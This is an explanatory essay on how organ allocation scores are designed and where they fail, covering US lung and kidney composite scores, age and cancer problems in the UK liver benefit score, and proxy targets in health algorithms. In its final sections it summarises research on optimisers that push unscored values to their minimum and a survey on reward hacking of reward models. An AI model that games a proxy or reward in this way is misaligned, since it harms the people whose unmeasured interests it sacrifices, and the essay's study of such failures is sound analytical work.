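A lung policy has too many outcomes to show in one chart with five options, and nobody can predict them from a table of weights. OPTN committees used to pick a few sets of weights, simulate them, and revise them if the results looked bad. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UNOS reversed the procedure. Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues argued in *Ethics-by-design* (2022) that people without technical training can take a fuller part in the debate if they can see the trade-offs.

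Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, explain the method, which has five steps.

1. The team draws many random sets of six weights, each adding up to 100%. It runs each set through a simulator that replays the waiting list and estimates deaths, travel distances and transplant rates for different groups. These runs are slow.
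2. For each outcome, the team fits a fast formula that predicts the simulator's result from the weights. In the published example, the formula is a straight line in each weight: deaths ≈ γ + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₆w₆. The team chooses γ and the βs to minimise the squared errors across all the sampled policies.
3. The committee sets targets. In the example, the largest gap in transplant rates between age groups may not exceed 0.36 transplants per patient-year of waiting, and the median journey may not exceed 167 nautical miles. Both limits are the old policy's own results.
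4. A linear program, a standard method for optimising straight-line formulas under limits, finds the weights with the fewest predicted deaths that meet every target.
5. The team tightens or loosens one target, solves again, and repeats. Plotting the best result for each value traces the Pareto frontier.

The team built this into a dashboard that returned weights within seconds. In one demonstration, the user asked for the fewest total deaths, with a median journey of at most 200 nautical miles and no fall in the transplant rate for children under 12. The resulting weights cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932, or 13%. Papalexopoulos and colleagues say the distance was maintained at 200 miles, but the old policy's median in their appendix is 167, so part of the gain may have come from longer journeys. But in a separate analysis, they found policies that matched the old median distance and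 still avoided more than 100 deaths a year, so the old tiers were a dominated policy in simulation.

The trade-off curve between waiting-list deaths and distance bent at a distance weight of about 10%. Lowering the weight further made lungs travel further but saved few extra lives, while raising it shortened journeys but quickly increased deaths. The committee chose 10% based on this analysis.

A bend in the frontier is a natural place to stop, but its position may depend on the method. A straight-line formula assumes that moving one point from distance to urgency has the same effect whether distance starts with 5 points or 50. The frontier is then made of straight segments and can bend only where a different set of targets becomes binding. Adding or removing a target could therefore move the bend, even if patients and hospitals stayed the same.

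For blood type, the team sampled 10,000 random sets of weights and used its framework to predict the transplant rate of each blood group. Patients with type O blood can receive organs only from type O donors, so extra points can compensate them for having fewer chances. As the weight on biological disadvantage rose, the transplant rate for type O rose and the rates for the other groups fell. A very large weight would have replaced one disparity with another. The committee used this result to help justify keeping blood type at 5%, within a total of 15% for biology.

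The simulator used data on patients and donors from 2009 to 2011, more than a decade before the score took effect. The OPTN changed the lung rules in 2017. The old data may still show the direction of each weight's effect, but they are a weaker basis for choosing between weights of 10% and 15%.

### Six scenarios with newer data

In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) simulated six ways of dividing 60 of the score's 100 points, varying the weight on distance and the ratio of points for waiting-list survival to points for post-transplant survival. Earlier work on preferences had fixed the other 40 points, with 15 for biology, 20 for children and 5 for former donors. The team ran each scenario ten times, using patients from 2018 and 2019, and averaged the results over two simulated years.

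| Rule | Distance weight | Waiting-list deaths | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tiers | – | 435 | 195 |
| Equal survival weights | 10% | 260 | 353 |
| Equal survival weights | 15% | 269 | 283 |
| Equal survival weights | 20% | 280 | 236 |
| Waiting list counts double | 10% | 231 | 345 |
| Waiting list counts double | 15% | 236 | 288 |
| Waiting list counts double | 20% | 247 | 245 |

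Deaths fell by at least 36% in every scenario. The number of transplants barely changed, from 5,056 under the tiers to between 5,064 and 5,102, so the improvement came from giving lungs to different people. Deaths fell most among the sickest quarter of patients. People aged 65 or over received 30% to 33% of the lungs, down from 36%, but fewer of them died waiting.

With equal survival weights, raising the distance weight from 10% to 15% shortens the median journey by 70 miles and adds nine deaths over two years. Raising it from 15% to 20% shortens the journey by only another 47 miles and adds eleven more deaths. Each mile saved therefore adds more deaths at higher weights, which fits the MIT curve. But Valapour and colleagues tested no distance weight below 10%, so their results can't confirm that lower weights would have saved few extra lives.

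The difference between 10% and 15% is also small compared with the variation between runs. The ten runs gave 251 to 270 deaths at 10% and 253 to 284 at 15%. The averages are more reliable than any single run, but a real two-year period is comparable to a single run, not to the average. When the OPTN moved to 15% in 2026, it reduced all the other weights, not just the survival weights, so Valapour's 15% scenario is close but not identical to the new policy. The board approved that change by emergency action, with public comment to follow (OPTN, 2026).

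The median also doesn't show that both short and long journeys increased. With equal survival weights and a distance weight of 10%, transplants from less than 50 miles away rose from 713 to 882, while those from 500 miles or more rose from 690 to 1,877. The share of lungs likely to need a flight fell slightly, from 81% to 79%, even though the median journey became much longer. A committee would therefore need a different target for limiting flights than for limiting very long journeys.

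At every distance weight, doubling the emphasis on the waiting list reduced deaths among the people on it. The committee still chose equal weights, because more lungs then went to the people likely to live longest after a transplant. At a distance weight of 10%, equal weights led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list. The share of recipients who died within two years was 23.4%, compared with 23.7% when the waiting list counted double, a difference of about 15 deaths among some 5,000 recipients. That difference is too small to offset the 29 deaths and could easily be due to variation between runs. The case for equal weights therefore depends on survival after the second year. The score counts five years of survival, but Valapour and colleagues lacked the follow-up data to report more than two.

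The projected benefits of the new system vary between studies. The dashboard example gave 13% fewer deaths, *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* projected about 20% lower waiting-list mortality, and Valapour and colleagues found 40% fewer waiting-list deaths for the weights that the committee chose. The studies used different patients, distance limits and definitions of deaths. All three project fewer deaths, and a committee should probably conclude no more than that from them.

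All the simulations also use records of earlier offers to estimate how likely a hospital is to accept an offer, but a new score may change which offers hospitals accept and how they list patients. Checking a simulator against history doesn't remove this problem. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* closely reproduced waiting lists, transplants and predicted survival from 2006 to 2017, but hospitals were responding to the rules in force in those years. Valapour and colleagues caution that simulations are best compared with one another and may not predict what happens under a new policy.

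### The kidney score

Kidneys were also supposed to get a composite score. The kidney committee drew its first weights from a public values exercise and focus groups. According to Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, the committee sent these weights in 2022 to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which runs the OPTN's simulations. It then turned to the MIT team and set objectives for each of ten attributes.

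These objectives can conflict even within a single attribute. The committee wanted to equalise access between patients with different levels of immune sensitisation, but also to maximise access for those who can't accept 99.9% or more of donors. An optimiser can't balance these goals until somebody decides how much more access the most sensitised patients may have than the others.

The planned score also allows weights to change with the donor. Kidneys with a short expected life are hard to place, and they spoil if the search takes too long. The committee considered giving nearby patients more points for these kidneys, a change that shortened the kidneys' journeys in simulation. It also considered removing the priority for children and former donors when offering these kidneys, because they rarely suit those patients and each refused offer takes time.

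A committee would struggle to explore this many options by simulating a few sets of weights at a time. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) note in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the tools for improving allocation policy have advanced little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. The MIT team's analysis showed the kidney committee how the priority given to each attribute related to the likely outcomes.

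An optimiser doesn't account for outcomes missing from its targets, and will make them worse if that improves a listed one. Until September 2023, the main aim of the kidney project was to convert the tiers into points with as little disruption as possible. The OPTN's board then told the committee to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused, reduce out-of-sequence allocation, and consider faster ways to place kidneys. By then the committee had already selected several optimised policies.

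In the lung work, the disparities that Papalexopoulos and colleagues list as targets cover age, sex, height and blood group, but not race. In most of Valapour's scenarios, transplant rates fell for Black and white candidates and rose for Latino candidates. The overall rate also fell, so these changes don't prove that the new score was less fair, but the listed targets would not have prevented a wider racial gap.

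For kidneys, the simulator first needed a way to predict the new outcomes. The Scientific Registry compared nine ways of modelling which kidneys hospitals accept and which go unused. Temple reports that the best one reproduced past patterns but slightly underestimated how many kidneys go unused. None could reliably predict cold ischaemic time, the hours a kidney spends chilled without a blood supply. This is a serious gap because hospitals become less likely to accept a kidney as that time increases.

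In July 2025, HRSA paused all new policy work on composite scores, including the kidney score, until the OPTN had made progress on out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) argues that the OPTN should deal with known problems in existing policies before writing new ones. According to OPTN (2025), many board members objected, and some asked whether the two projects could run in parallel. HRSA answered that the end of the pause would depend on progress rather than a set date. Adjustments to the lung score could continue.

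*HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (Lynch, 2025) describes the pause as mainly practical, because the OPTN had limited funds and urgent safety work. To restart, the OPTN must submit a plan to remedy out-of-sequence allocation of lungs and a plan to monitor the next organ that gets a composite score, which could be the heart. The kidney project was still on hold in November 2025, according to the OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). In March 2026, the group working on out-of-sequence allocation was moving from assessment to planning (OPTN, 2026), and the older tiers still determined who was offered a kidney.

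## When the predicted outcome stands for the wrong thing

Weights set how much each attribute counts. Someone must also decide what each attribute measures, which for a model's output means choosing what the model predicts. Changing the predicted outcome can shift organs from one group of patients to another even if every weight stays the same.

The quantity that a model learns to predict is its target. Suppose a transplant service wants to know how many years of life each patient would gain from a transplant. Its records follow patients for only five years, so it makes the gain within five years the target. The total error for each patient then has two parts:

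prediction − true gain = (prediction − target) + (target − true gain)

An accuracy test compares predictions with recorded values of the target, so it can detect only the error in the first bracket. Even if that error is zero, the model may rank patients badly because the target leaves out most of what they stand to gain. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, calls mismeasurement of the target "label bias". The United Kingdom's liver score has had problems with both its predictions and its target.

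### How the UK liver score works

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has ranked most adults who need a liver by their Transplant Benefit Score. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, says the change aims to get more years of life from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Its report for the year to March 2025 counted 781 people on the waiting list.

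The score estimates the treatment effect on survival, w₁ − w₀, but looks only five years ahead:

benefit score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Each term can be at most 1,826 days. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the methods paper for an update of the score, describes the two survival models behind it. Like the lung score's models, each adjusts a standard survival curve to the patient. Survival ends in the waiting-list model when the patient dies or becomes too ill for a transplant, and in the transplant model when the patient dies or the new liver fails.

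NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 patient characteristics that enter the score, including age, type of liver disease, blood test results and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours. Six more describe the donor, such as age and whether they had diabetes, so a patient's score changes from one donated liver to the next.

The score applies to livers from donors who have died by brain-stem criteria, after the most urgent patients and a few other groups have been offered them. The software then offers the liver by benefit score with a probability of 90%, and otherwise by waiting time to people with unusual syndromes that the score doesn't cover. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to regional centres, which choose the recipient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety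 Month Review*, 2,389 of 6,623 liver transplants had been allocated through the benefit ranking by September 2025.

Survival without a transplant is especially hard to predict. Patients leave the waiting-list records when they get a liver, and centres have usually given livers to those in most danger. If analysts treat these patients as ordinary dropouts, waiting looks safer than it is. The methods paper corrects for this by giving extra weight to patients who resembled the transplanted ones but were still waiting. Weighting can't supply data for the later years, because few patients wait more than two years. For the update, a working group therefore drew up a clinically plausible survival curve with help from other registries, and much of the five-year prediction depends on that curve.

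### Cancer patients and a faulty prediction

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues tested the score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added liver cancer to the same patients' data and recalculated it. Predicted survival without a transplant roughly doubled with one small tumour and rose by about half with a large one. A cancer diagnosis therefore made an offer less likely.

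In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. They were also 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. This figure doesn't by itself prove the predictions wrong, since patients who get few offers have more time to deteriorate. The simulated patients are better evidence because they differed only in their cancer.

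Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, from transplant hospitals in Leeds and London, defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). According to a reader's comment on a later essay about the scheme, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. Cancer patients on the UK list do have healthier livers on average. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre, compared with 57 for other patients. But Attia and colleagues compared patients with the same blood results, so healthier livers can't explain their finding. Cancer returning after a transplant can't explain the absurd prediction either, because that prediction was about survival without a transplant.

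*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an essay by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, suggests a cause. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different groups of people, and nothing ensured that their predictions were consistent.

According to the methods paper, the original models included the year a patient joined the list, and treated every new patient as if they had joined in the earliest year of the data. For patients without cancer that was 2006, when the risk of death or deterioration was the highest of the seven years. By 2012 it was a third lower. For cancer patients the earliest year was 2009, when the estimated risk was about half that of 2010 and two-fifths that of 2011, though these estimates were based on few patients. New patients without cancer were therefore scored as if they had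 joined in an unusually bad year, and new patients with cancer as if they had joined in a fairly good one, which may have led to fewer cancer patients receiving livers.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. It used data from more recent patients, took 2013–2016 as the reference period for both groups, and kept only characteristics with a statistically significant effect. The working group that prepared the update included Ian Rowe, one of the score's critics, and Varuna Aluvihare, one of its defenders.

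The updated waiting-list model also produced an odd result for patients without cancer. It estimated that those in hospital had about half the risk of otherwise identical patients at home, so being in hospital lowered a patient's score. NHS Blood and Transplant set that effect to zero in May 2023. Its review doesn't give the reason, but it was probably that the estimate was implausible. The effect was statistically significant, but that was a poor test of whether it was real.

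### Young patients and a five-year limit

Correcting such predictions would not settle the complaint about age. In an invented example, the models perfectly predict how long two patients would live with and without a transplant. Frost is 28 and would live three more years without a transplant and 35 more years with one. Lund is 64 and would live one more year without a transplant and 13 more years with one.

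| Years counted | Frost's gain | Lund's gain | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Lund |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | Lund |
| 20 | 17 | 12 | Frost |
| Whole lifetime | 32 | 12 | Frost |

With a five-year limit, the score misses 30 of the 32 years that Frost would gain and 8 of the 12 that Lund would gain. Lund ranks ahead of Frost, and still does with a ten-year limit. If two patients would both outlive the limit H with a transplant, each one's counted gain is H − w₀, so the patient who would die sooner without a transplant always comes first. The score then favors the sickest, although its name refers to benefit. Frost overtakes Lund only when the limit passes 15 years.

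Narayanan and colleagues report that about 85% of real patients survive for five years, and note that predicted survival with a transplant is around four and a half years for most groups. Because this prediction varies so little, it hardly affects the ranking, just as any attribute has little effective weight when most candidates get the same rating on it.

In 2024, researchers published a test of the score on patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the list. The researchers calculated benefit scores from these patients' ages and blood results, combined with representative synthetic data. In the table, all figures are medians, and UKELD is the blood-test severity score that British doctors used before 2018.

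| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger patients were equally ill by UKELD and by the severity scores used in the United States and much of Europe, but the older group's benefit score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of that gap comes from the 598-day difference in predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to score that high.

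A 64-year-old may really die that much sooner than a 28-year-old with the same blood results. Age could indicate a risk that blood tests miss, in which case the earlier severity scores were unfair to older patients. But the Edinburgh researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions.

Readers can't work out from the methods paper how age affects the predicted risk, because a key number is rounded too heavily. The waiting-list model for patients without cancer multiplies the risk by 0.87 for each year of age, and then by another factor for each unit of age squared. The paper's table prints that second factor as 1.00. If it is really 1.001, a 60-year-old has about a quarter of the risk of an otherwise identical 30-year-old. If it is 1.002, the 60-year-old has more than three times the risk. However, Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data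 scientist, and his team have built a web calculator that lets patients see how their score changes with age.

The five-year limit matters even if the age effect is right. The methods paper gives the transplant models' concordance, a standard accuracy measure equal to the chance that a model correctly picks which of two patients will survive longer. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The updated models scored between 0.60 and 0.61, and the original ones scored 0.62 for patients without cancer and 0.70 for those with it. These results are weak, but even with perfect models for both survival times, Frost would still come second, as in the table above.

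The developers chose five years because they lacked data from longer follow-up. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would undercount what young adults gain. The undercounting is probably large for typical patients too. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who did and didn't receive a liver. Those with moderately severe disease had a life expectancy of 11.1 years with a transplant and 4.5 without. Part of that difference may reflect which patients doctors chose for transplant. Even so, well over half of the life after a transplant lies beyond the five-year limit.

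### Evidence that the scheme saves lives

The scheme's developers have a serious case for it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated three ways of ranking patients: by survival without a transplant, by survival with one, and by the difference between the two. They judged ranking by the difference best, based on waiting-list deaths and patients' total years of life. In the scheme's first two years, waiting-list mortality fell significantly, survival from the date of listing rose, and survival after a transplant did not worsen.

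The national list may explain some of that improvement. It was introduced at the same time as the benefit score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that it helped very ill patients get livers in regions where livers had been scarce. Comparing the years before and after 2018 can't separate the effects of the two changes, or show whether ranking by need alone would have done as well on a national list.

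Later figures are less impressive. In the 90-month review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% in the three years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The share within two years was 12% to 14% before and has been 9% to 14% since. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted transplants in some of those years, so the worst figures may be weak evidence about the score. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

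Recipients also became significantly older, as livers moved from younger to older patients. An older waiting list doesn't explain this, because the median age of people joining the list has stayed between 54 and 56, compared with 55 before the scheme. Death rates on the list became more equal across ages, which is a success if the objective is for everyone to face the same risk of dying while they wait. The shift is harder to reconcile with the scheme's stated aim of gaining more life-years, because a younger person who dies usually loses more of them.

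Suppose a new rule prevents ten deaths among patients like Lund and causes five among patients like Frost. Deaths on the list fall by five, but patients lose 40 years of life overall, because preventing the ten deaths gains 120 years and the five additional deaths lose 160.

A simulation may also miss this if its measure of success has the same limit as the score. In the simulations for the 2022 update, the total for a patient who got a liver was the time already spent waiting plus the transplant model's predicted survival, which stops at five years, so the 30 years that Frost would live after that added nothing.

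Young adults can get priority for a liver under the score. NHS Blood and Transplant said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through it in three years, and another 285 through other routes. It was responding to Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who had told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The counts don't show whether young adults get priority as often as they should, because they don't include how many were waiting or how ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites NHS figures, reported by the BBC, that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

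### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme for about a year and presented draft recommendations to patients on 23 September 2025, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025). PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for a review of how the score treats age, for peer review of the algorithm, and for quality of life to count in the ranking.

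A score can omit quality of life as well as later years of survival. If it counts only days alive, it gives no credit for relieving exhausting symptoms that a patient may live with for years. But scores that adjust years of life for quality can give disabled people lower priority, as Narayanan and colleagues point out.

The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the benefit score. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), its statisticians were still helping late that year to evaluate and carry out any changes the review required.

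Narayanan and colleagues propose three remedies for the age gap, each with a drawback.

- Collect more and better data. This would allow a longer limit, but the table for Frost and Lund suggests that the limit may have to be much longer to change the order. Nobody has followed today's transplant patients for 30 years, so the later years would have to come from extrapolation.
- Constrain the ages of recipients to match what society thinks fair. More young adults would get livers, but the score would still rank them against one another by five-year benefit.
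- Remove age from the score, the option they like least. Two patients with the same disease and blood results would then score about the same at any age. If older patients really are in more danger, more of them would die waiting.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Many used a commercial algorithm to choose the patients by predicting the cost of each person's care in the following year. Cost was easy to measure and seemed a reasonable stand-in for illness.

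Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the algorithm at a large teaching hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm predicted its target, cost, accurately. The researchers then compared the patients' health, which the algorithm had not predicted. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The American healthcare system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, and the algorithm accurately predicted this lower spending.

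Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. The figure would have been 46.5% if the algorithm had given equally ill patients equal priority regardless of race.

The researchers also trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A count of conditions is still a proxy, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, but it was much closer than cost to what the programme was for. Working with the algorithm's maker, the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut the racial gap in illness at a given score by 84%.

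Coots and colleagues find a similar problem in other medical scores. The Framingham Risk Score, which doctors used to decide who should take drugs to prevent heart disease, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well in Black patients but didn't predict heart failure, which was more common among them. Researchers responded by building a model whose broader target included heart failure and stroke.

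They are more sceptical of attempts to fix a score by equalising decisions between groups. In data from a lung cancer screening trial, the usual threshold of 2% risk would select 62% of white people, 74% of Black people and about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people. Selecting every group at the same rate as white people would mean raising the threshold for Black people to about 2.6%, which would deny screening to some who would benefit. Asian and Hispanic people would be screened at risks as low as 1.2%, at which the harms probably outweigh the benefits.

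Changing the target can also create a new bias. Some lung cancer models predict the years of life that screening would add, rather than cancer alone. These models may give Black Americans lower priority because they have a lower life expectancy than white Americans, for reasons that include income and where they live. A liver score with a lifetime horizon would have the same problem. It would put Frost ahead of Lund, but it could also put a 28-year-old from a prosperous area ahead of an equally ill 28-year-old from a poor one.

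## Why raising one measure can lower the others

Choosing people by a score can worsen results on whatever the score leaves out, even when every attribute in it measures the right thing and nobody games it. This happens if people who do well on the scored attributes tend to do badly on another one, or if two objectives compete for the same resource.

### Selecting on one trait

Suppose a housing agency ranks applicants by how likely they are to keep a tenancy (their tenancy rating) and ignores their need, meaning how much danger they are in while homeless. People in more danger are somewhat more likely to lose a tenancy, so the two traits have a correlation of −0.3. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant and jointly follow a normal distribution, an applicant's expected need is −0.3 times their tenancy rating.

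If the agency houses a share p of the applicants, the average tenancy rating of those housed is φ(c)/p, where c is the cut-off and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the top 10%, c is 1.28 and the average is 0.1755/0.1, or 1.75. Average need in this group is −0.3 × 1.75 = −0.53, which is about the 30th percentile of all applicants.

| Share housed | Tenancy rating, need ignored | Need, need ignored | Tenancy rating, need at half weight | Need, need at half weight |
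|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.24 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 1.27 | −0.38 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.53 | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −0.80 | 2.32 | 0.55 |

The correlation is the same in every row, but scarcity raises the cut-off, so the average tenancy rating of those selected rises and their average need falls in proportion. If 400 people applied for one flat, the person selected would average about 3 on tenancy and −0.9 on need. A match run for an adult donor's lungs has about 400 candidates.

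In the last two columns, the score is the tenancy rating plus half of need. For the top 10%, this lowers the average tenancy rating by 0.22 and raises average need by 0.89. A weight of only 0.3 on need would bring average need back to zero and lower the average tenancy rating by 0.08. As the weight rises, need increases by less for each unit of tenancy rating lost. The increase is 6.5 units for the first 0.3 of weight, 2.5 for the step from 0.3 to 0.5, and 1.4 for the step from 0.5 to equal weight.

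Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, prove that returns never increase along the Pareto frontier when a policy selects people by two predicted scores, so each further gain in one objective requires giving up at least as much of the other as the equal gain before it. A policy that starts with a single objective can therefore make its first gains in a second while giving up little of the first. In data on roughly 40,000 YouTube videos, they found that counting quality as well as popularity could raise average quality substantially with almost no loss of user engagement.

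Real attributes are often skewed or, like child status, binary, so the exact figures in the table won't apply to them. The sign of the correlation matters more. If the correlation were +0.3, ignoring need would raise average need among the top 10% by 0.53 and do much less harm.

### Omitted objectives under full optimisation

A program may do more damage if it can change things directly than if it only chooses among people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a program that improves a proxy as far as it can. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. The attributes share a limited resource, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

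The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the program could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a scored attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

The lowest possible value may still be tolerable, but the second theorem covers cases where it isn't. For any level of total value, however low, the program will end at or below that level if two conditions hold. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, every large enough change in any direction must either be impossible or leave people below that level. The second condition holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less value per unit of resource as it grows.

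Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with a little of those two and plenty of the others, and that none of the four can fall below zero.

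| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who checked only partway through would conclude that the proxy was working well.

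One remedy is to limit the program's impact by holding the omitted attributes at their starting levels. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But in the example the site has already used the whole resource, so freezing diversity and well-being keeps the total at 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that protecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes is difficult.

The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals so that it includes the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource. At the start, a unit of resource adds seven times as much value through revenue as through diversity, so the original proxy is a good choice. Once all four attributes are at 5, each adds the same value per unit, and the designer should stop. Updating the proxy works only if the program wastes none of what it takes from the omitted attributes and changes the attributes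 only slightly between reviews. Combining the two remedies can reach the best total. At each review, the program trades the attribute most worth raising against the one least worth raising and leaves the rest alone.

Updating may also help less each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research on reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's answers. Retraining these models on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but the gains shrank with each round.

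### What carries over to allocation

Organ allocation meets the first condition, a shared resource, because a heart that goes to one patient can't go to another. But objectives don't always compete. In simulation, the old tier system for allocating lungs was a dominated policy, so a new policy could improve several outcomes at once.

The housing agency can't trade an applicant's need for a better tenancy rating, because each applicant has a fixed combination of attributes. Average need therefore fell to −0.53 rather than to the lowest value on the list. How far the average of an omitted attribute falls depends on the combinations of attributes among the people waiting.

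The theorem's unlimited loss is also impossible here, because deaths on a waiting list can't exceed the number of people on it and a group's transplant rate can't go below zero. A group could still lose all its transplants. The theorem also requires exchanges to become less favorable as they continue. If each life-year lost in the north always added one in the south, and people valued both equally, the total would never change. A composite score does use fixed exchange rates, but the people who set its weights may care much more about a region's last ten transplants than about the first ten it loses.

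Objectives can both agree and conflict in heart allocation. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, simulated US heart allocation with records from April to December 2019. They tuned the weights of a composite score to maximize the years of life gained.

| Rule | Life-years gained per month |
|---|---|
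| Current US tiers | 1,422 |
| Composite score with tuned weights | 2,354 |
| Largest predicted gain first | 3,280 |
| Perfect knowledge of future donors and patients | 3,475 |

The rule with perfect foresight also had the lowest death rate on the waiting list, although it aimed only at life-years. Outcomes became less equal between blood types, however. The composite score reduced deaths among patients with type AB blood, who can accept a heart from a donor of any type, but it raised death rates for patients with types A and B, whom nothing in the objective protected. The simulation assumed that hospitals accept every offer, so the real figures would differ.

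The MIT team's targets for lungs partly applied the first remedy, because they protected only the outcomes the team listed. The 2026 change to the lung weights updated the proxy, three years after the score took effect.

### Noise, extremes and broken causal links

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this happens. One is gaming by other people, and three others need no reaction from anyone being scored.

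**Noise.** If a measurement is the true value plus random error, choosing the highest measurements also favours large positive errors. Suppose the errors vary as much as the true values do. The top 10% by measurement then look 2.5 standard deviations above average but are only 1.2 above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this is the easiest variant to correct, using Bayesian statistics. The correction pulls noisier measurements further towards the average. It changes the ranking only when some people's measurements are less reliable than others', as they may be for groups with little data.

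The heart simulation may have the same problem. It credits each transplant with the predicted gain that the third rule used to choose the patient, so it counts overestimates as years of life. The composite score doesn't use that prediction directly, so the third rule's lead of about 900 life-years a month is probably too large.

Noise also reduces how well a policy can do on two objectives together. Rolf and colleagues prove that a policy using imperfect predictions can never do better on one objective than a policy using the true values can, if both do equally well on the other. In the housing example, if the agency's measure of need contained as much error as real variation, the top 10% at half weight would average 1.36 on tenancy and 0.32 on need, instead of 1.53 and 0.36.

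**Extremes.** A relationship that holds for ordinary cases may fail for unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. A ranking puts extreme scores at the top, so rare but large errors can fill the first places. If an agency ranks 10,000 applicants perfectly by need, except that a data-entry fault gives ten random people the highest score, those ten people take the first ten places.

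| Places | Share that go to the ten faulty records | Average need of those housed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

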